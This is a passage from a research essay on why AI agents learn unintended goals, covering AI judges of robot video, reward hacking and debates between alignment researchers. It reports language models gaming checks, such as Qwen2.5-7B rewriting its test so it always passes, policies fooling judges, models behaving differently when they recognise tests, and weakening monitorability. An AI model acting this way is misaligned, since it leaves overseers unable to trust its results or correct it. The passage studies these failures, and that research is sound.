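Judges of robot video seem to share fewer errors, but still more than chance would produce. In *FailBench*, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 were each wrong on about a quarter of attempts. Of the attempts that at least one of them got wrong, both got 27% wrong, compared with about 14% if their errors were independent. A vote among the three best judges scored 0.78 and cost about three times as much as using the best judge alone, which scored 0.76.

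These overlaps come from policies that were not trained against the judges, and such training could make the overlaps larger. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhou in which language models trained on a judge's verdicts about maths answers. The judge passed more and more answers while accuracy stayed flat, and judges from other model families also accepted the wrong answers. So a second judge's agreement is fairly weak evidence that the policy is right, though its rejection is a useful warning.

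### Checks that do not depend on a second opinion

A simulator can record directly which drawer opened. Where such a record is available, it is the best safeguard, as long as the engineers keep it out of training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example for language models. The model has to solve an arithmetic puzzle, and the training reward depends on a test program that the model can edit. A separate, exact check of the arithmetic is not used in training.

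One model, Qwen2.5-7B, first learned from about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which showed cheating. After reinforcement learning, it cheated in 96% of attempts, mostly by rewriting the test so that it always passed. The training reward alone would have made its performance look near-perfect.

An exact check covers only what somebody thought to measure, as the hallucinated oracle in NetHack showed. A test of the learned goal therefore needs to record the positions of all the drawers. Results from simulation may also fail to carry over to a real robot.

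On real robots, the closest equivalent is for people to label a random sample of attempts. Those labels can also be used to calibrate a judge, which then marks thousands of attempts, but Lee and colleagues showed that this gives a more precise estimate than the success rate among the labelled attempts only if the judge is accurate enough. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, both must exceed about 0.85, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. A robot judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.77 falls short of this standard.

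The judge can still contribute. A method called PPI++, which Fiedler found more reliable than the simple correction, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{test}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the success rate that people found in the labelled sample, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the judge's pass rates on the test attempts and on that sample. The method chooses $\lambda$ to reduce random error, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero and the result depends almost entirely on the human labels. In Fiedler's biology example, the method correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

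Engineers can also examine the policy's internal representations. Some failure detectors read a robot policy's internal states while it acts, but Navasardyan and colleagues report that these detectors lose accuracy with clutter, new objects and reworded instructions, which a goal test typically includes. Even if engineers find the right concept inside the network, they would still have to block parts of the model, as with π0.5, and see whether its behaviour changes.

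Mahmoud and colleagues found a simpler signal in the policy's probabilities. They had the policy write answers with the marking criteria in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the criteria. During training, changes in this gap closely tracked the panel's scores, and under the weak judge the gap stopped closing at about the time those scores peaked. Engineers can use the gap to detect when training has stopped helping, but not to identify the goal the policy has learned instead.

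### Agents that recognise the test

A language-model agent may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Goal tests are especially prone to this, because a situation built to make two goals conflict can easily look contrived.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's own tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal states linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that, it's hard to know how far to adjust a good result.

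Watching agents in ordinary use would avoid the artificial setting, but that is getting harder too. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let monitors catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening. In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than the team had expected.

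## Is the division between specifying and learning a goal sound?

Misspecification and misgeneralization need different remedies only if they are different problems. Some researchers think they are, and that a better reward fixes only misspecification. Others think that models that understand language make both problems much easier to solve, that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about what people want, or that the division itself is misleading.

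The division works well for diagnosing failures in small environments, but it is a less reliable guide to building agents. Its critics mostly object to this second use.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

Shah and colleagues' paper, subtitled "Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals", extends the argument about CoinRun's reward to any kind of training. If two functions both score well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere, inductive biases and chance effects, such as the starting weights, determine which one the network learns.

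In one example, an agent in a grid world gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. The agent trained in attempts of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields made sense. In tests of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. When only the length of the training attempts was changed, to 100 steps, and the reward stayed the same, the agent behaved almost exactly like one trained in attempts of 200.

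The training data was enough to tell the goals apart, since the agent earned points for apples and never for shields. But an agent that always preferred shields still did well in short attempts.

A weakness of this diagnosis is that it requires knowing how the reward would have scored a situation outside training. Shah and colleagues ran into this problem with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant trained on people's preferences, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. They suspect that it had trained mostly on innocent questions, where an informative answer was always right, which would make the advice a case of misgeneralization. However, OpenAI had told the people comparing answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, which would make it misspecification. One of InstructGPT's authors guessed that the people comparing answers would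 have disagreed with each other, and the case remains unclassified.

Researchers can also label the same failure differently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with whatever assigns its reward, as a possible kind of goal misgeneralization. But a tampering agent earns a very high reward, so tampering would count as misspecification under Langosco and colleagues' criterion.

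With a pretrained judge, engineers can at least show it the new situation and see the score. But as with the reward programs in the corridor, what we call the failure may then depend on a score that never affected the policy. This is a problem with the labels more than with the argument.

### Goals written in words

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that both problems largely disappear in language agents. A language agent is a program built around a large language model, with text files that list the agent's beliefs, desires and plans. The program repeatedly prompts the model to update these files and choose the next action. In one simulated town, a character called Sam Moore woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking other residents for their votes. The goal was a sentence in a file, and nobody had trained the agent on a reward for winning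 votes.

In one example of misspecification, an agent was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside, so it flipped the brick over. A designer could tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and the model would interpret the instruction as ruling out just flipping the brick.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a similar argument about misgeneralization. An agent that knows it has to open chests, and that keys are only a means to that end, has no reason to collect more keys than it needs. Training an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line left unclear whether colour or shape mattered, but a designer can tell a language agent which one does. Starace similarly argues that a sentence is compatible with fewer tasks than a reward is, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assume a model that already knows what the words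 mean.

This is a good answer to CoinRun, because a capable language model told to get the coin would probably not run past it. But they draw a much larger conclusion. In two illustrative calculations, they take an estimate of about 10% for the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of advanced AI and reduce it to 1.9% or even 0.05%.

The main objection is that a trained model has to interpret the sentence in the file, and that model may have misgeneralized. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite InstructGPT's advice on stealing as a likely example. Shah and colleagues give another, from DeepMind's language model Gopher. Its prompt contained ten worked examples, each an arithmetic expression with two unknown variables whose values the model had to ask for. The prompt also included an instruction to give the answer once the model knew all the values. When an expression had no unknowns, Gopher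 still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?" The instruction was clear, but the examples also fitted the rule "ask at least one question before answering".

Gopher is old, and current models would surely do better on this task. But π0.5 showed the same conflict between an instruction and a habit when it reached for where the named object used to be.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider that the underlying model might have its own goals. They reply that the model doesn't know its answers are controlling an agent, that its weights don't change while the agent operates, and that it could carry out a long-term plan only by writing it in the agent's memory, where people could read it. This reply is much less convincing now that companies train language models to work as agents and some models recognise when they are being tested.

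One reader of their essay raised a different problem. As the world changes, the model may lack a concept it needs to interpret its goal sensibly, and a clearly written sentence would not supply that concept.

### Was the hard part knowing or caring?

Matthew Barnett started a long argument about this in 2023 with *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. It was aimed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI. Barnett thought GPT-4 should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic.

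The argument distinguishes an AI that understands human values from a function people can consult to learn how good an outcome is. An AI that understands our values might lie about them or stay silent, and then it would not provide such a function. Barnett quotes MIRI researchers describing the function as hard to obtain. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room when told to fill a cauldron. The first difficulty Soares named was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett argued that by 2023 one could ask GPT-4 whether a flooded room was a good outcome and get an answer about as sensible as most people's.

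Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about good outcomes, or that its judgements would make another AI care about them. Rewarding an agent according to a pretrained model's judgements puts the proposal into practice on a small scale, but it also doesn't guarantee that the agent will care about what the model rewards.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because it makes them harder to get into an AI's preferences. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful but wouldn't solve the main problem. Barnett answered that he had explicitly said in the post that he was not making the claim Yudkowsky rebutted.

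Rob Bensinger, who had worked on MIRI's write-ups of the cauldron example, said it was a theoretical toy problem. MIRI wanted a simple formal description of an optimizer that would fill the cauldron without major side effects, and nobody could write one. Machines that filled buckets already existed, but they did not solve this problem. A critic replied that MIRI's claims had been about general AI systems, and that GPT-4 is roughly such a system.

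For pretrained rewards, the relevant question in this dispute is whether a good judge makes it easier to get another system to care about what is good. One reader summarised Barnett's case in a way that Barnett accepted: "call GPT and ask it what's good" is a very short instruction that points to something very complicated, so there is less to get right. Another objected that "phone a random person and ask" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others answered that a language model, unlike a stranger on the phone, could be part of the agent and share everything it knows about a decision.

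Training with a judge falls somewhere in between. The short instruction is no longer part of the system unless the finished policy also consults the judge while acting, as Kim and colleagues' agents did.

Another reply in the same discussion makes the problem more precise. Suppose training tends to find the simplest goal that fits the reward, and let $K(g \mid W)$ be the number of bits needed to pick out goal $g$ using the agent's model of the world, $W$. If each extra bit halves a goal's chances, then

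$$\frac{P(\text{intended})}{P(\text{proxy})} = 2^{\,K(\text{proxy}\mid W)\,-\,K(\text{intended}\mid W)}.$$

A better model of the world makes every goal easier to pick out. For example, pretraining might shorten the description of the intended goal from 40 bits to 12 and that of the proxy from 37 to 9. The intended goal still takes 3 more bits to describe, so the odds against it are still 8 to 1. Pretraining helps only if it simplifies the intended goal more than its rivals. That is plausible for collecting coins, since the rival goal, "run to the right", was already simple. It is much less clear when the rival is "do what the judge will approve of", because a language model can probably pick out that goal easily too.

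A year later, Barnett regretted the post's careless wording but not its content, and restated one of its main ideas, that older thought experiments imagined an AI that would pursue a badly stated goal literally and to an extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user meant. This claim is about behaviour, so it bears on learned goals more directly than GPT-4's skill as a judge does. It describes ordinary use fairly well, but ordinary requests rarely make the intended goal conflict with another plausible goal, so they provide limited evidence about which goal a model has learned.

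### Reward as a chisel

Yudkowsky and Barnett both accept that stating a goal and instilling it are separate problems. Alex Turner thinks separating them makes alignment look harder than it is. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner's fullest statement of the case, criticises the plan of first writing an objective that captures what people want and then building an agent that cares only about that objective. Turner thinks either step may be harder than alignment itself, and that neither is necessary.

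Turner compares reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't care about lifted paws, but the treat makes the next step easier to teach. Similarly, a reward matters because of how it changes the network, and it need not describe the goal.

Turner would worry about an agent that did adopt the objective as its goal. If an agent cares about getting a high rating for its diamond-making plans, it doesn't care about diamonds, and it has a reason to look for plans that fool the rater. Turner is 95% confident that a superintelligent agent could find such plans. By this reasoning, a very capable agent that had learned to maximise a judge's score would be dangerous even if the judge had been right throughout training.

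Turner's main evidence comes from people. The brain has circuits that reward us for things like eating sugar, but a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not trying to activate them. Learning from those rewards gave him values that concern something other than the rewards. Turner contrasts him with a patient, described in a 1986 journal article, who could stimulate her own brain through an electrode and did so for whole days, neglecting her family and her health. Human values therefore arose in creatures that did not adopt their reward as their goal. This shows that a learner can acquire values without making reward its goal, but not that engineers know how to produce that result in a neural network.

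Turner also cites as support the experiment in which GPT-4o-mini learned to hack from honest answers, because it shows that the reasoning behind an answer matters as well as the answer. One reader pointed out a gap in this argument. Training makes the written reasoning more likely, but it may do so through whatever change to the network is easiest, which need not strengthen the computation that first produced the reasoning.

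The most direct reply is that some agents do pursue reward. *when is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer gwern argued, against Turner, that this is true of a broad range of algorithms. Turner's argument was about policy gradients and is less convincing for an agent that plans using a model of what earns reward. Turner has since conceded that language models already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward.

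Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a model that reliably chooses reward when it must choose between reward and completing the task. Højmark and colleagues did not test o3 for this. They found that o3's beliefs about the grader increasingly affected its behaviour, which is a weaker result but makes the kind of model Turner describes easier to imagine.

Turner reports that Rohin Shah, the first author of the misgeneralization paper, compares "training optimizes the network for reward" to Newtonian mechanics and the chisel view to quantum mechanics, which is more accurate but harder to use. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Shah and colleagues require only that the agent behave as intended in new situations, not that it adopt the reward function as its goal. Turner's criticism applies much more to the two-step plan than to their diagnosis.

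### Is "misgeneralization" the right word?

In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Soares objects to the term "misgeneralization" by comparing two hypothetical AIs that both tell jokes and buy people flowers during training. The first cares about making people happy, but its concept of happiness differs slightly from ours, and once it is powerful it locks everyone in cells and keeps them on opiates. The second never cared about happiness. It had a mixture of other goals that happened to produce kind behavior during training, and once it is powerful it mostly pursues those. Engineers would have to correct the first AI's concept of happiness, whereas they would have to get the second to care about one particular thing at all.

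Soares thinks "misgeneralization" is an especially bad term for the second case because it implies that the AI had the right idea and applied it wrongly. The humans who invented contraception were not misapplying a concept of reproductive fitness that had previously guided them. The practical worry is that people who confuse the two cases will expect smarter models to solve the problem. GPT-4 could already explain why drugging people doesn't make them happy in the relevant sense, but a model can explain this without being guided by it.

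*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), one of Soares's targets, defines goal misgeneralization as competently advancing an unintended high-level goal, a definition that covers both AIs. It also gives a reason not to rely on greater intelligence. If an agent plans using a world model and a separate, biased reward model, a better world model makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

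Steven Byrnes defended the word "misgeneralization" in a reply to Soares. He argued that "generalization" can simply mean whatever an agent does in situations where it got no feedback, and "mis" can mean that the programmer intended something else, as when someone says their software did the wrong thing. The definition of a learned goal as the best predictor of behaviour works the same way.

Soares's distinction still has observable consequences. An agent with one slightly wrong concept should make consistent choices, while an agent with a mixture of goals might choose differently when the balance between them shifts. Brown and Young's agents, which valued colours and shapes separately, look more like agents with a mixture of goals.

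A more technical complaint came from one of the researchers who had defined goal misgeneralization in the CoinRun paper. The definition gives the reward function the form

$$R: S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R},$$

where $S$ is the set of possible states of the environment and $A$ the set of actions. An agent misgeneralizes if it competently appears to optimize some other function $R'$ of the same form. But an agent's goal can concern things that are not in $S$ at all. A language model playing CoinRun might know about the computer that runs the game and the company that reads the scores, and "make the company's records show a win" is not a function of where the character and the coin are. The researcher added that it is also questionable to extend a reward function beyond the situations in training, but knew of no better definition.

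This hardly matters for the original CoinRun agent, because it presumably has no model of anything outside the level. But the more an agent knows about its own training, the more possible goals the definition leaves out, including some kinds of approval-seeking.

### What each position predicts

None of these writers was discussing an agent trained on a pretrained reward in particular, but their arguments have fairly direct implications for one. Suppose engineers give a language-model agent a more accurate judge and leave its training situations unchanged:

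| Position | Effect of the more accurate judge | Effect of telling the agent the goal in words |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | None on the learned goal if the training rewards stay the same | Helps if it makes the intended goal more likely than its rivals |
| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | Small, because the sentence supplies the goal | Largely solves both problems |
| Barnett | A better statement of what people value, with no guarantee that the agent adopts it | Usually leads to what the user meant |
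| Yudkowsky and Soares | Little help with the hard part | The agent understands the goal but may not care about it |
| Turner | None if the training rewards stay the same, and otherwise not necessarily good | Can help by changing what the reward reinforces |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument applies only to agents that understand language. It therefore doesn't cover a small policy that starts from random weights, and little dispute remains about that case.

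The positions differ more about an agent that understands its instructions. Engineers could tell a language model to collect the coin, confirm that it goes to coins in unusual places, and then train it in the original CoinRun levels. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would expect it to still go to the coin after this training. If it started running past coins, training would have strengthened a habit that overrode the instruction. π0.5 is the closest existing case and gives some reason to expect the habit to override the instruction, but it learned its habits from demonstrations and doesn't reason in words as a language agent does.

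Researchers could test Turner's view against the two-step plan by comparing an accurate judge with a reward that deliberately doesn't describe the goal, such as one given early in training just for approaching coins. The two-step plan treats any mismatch between the reward and the intended goal as a flaw, whereas on Turner's view the inaccurate reward might leave the agent with a better goal. Jose and Stastny's experiment with a changed prompt fits Turner's view, because the model became much less misaligned even though its reward was as faulty as before. But correcting the reward also worked, so the experiment doesn't settle which view is right.

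Turner also suggests concentrating on the early and middle parts of training, because a sufficiently capable AI could eventually control its own updates. By this reasoning, an engineer who can use an accurate judge for only half of the training run should use it in the first half. An engineer concerned only with which situations distinguish the goals would use it whenever those situations occur. Brown and Young's results support Turner's advice only weakly, since earlier goals persisted but the order of training mattered much less than which objects the agents had trained on.
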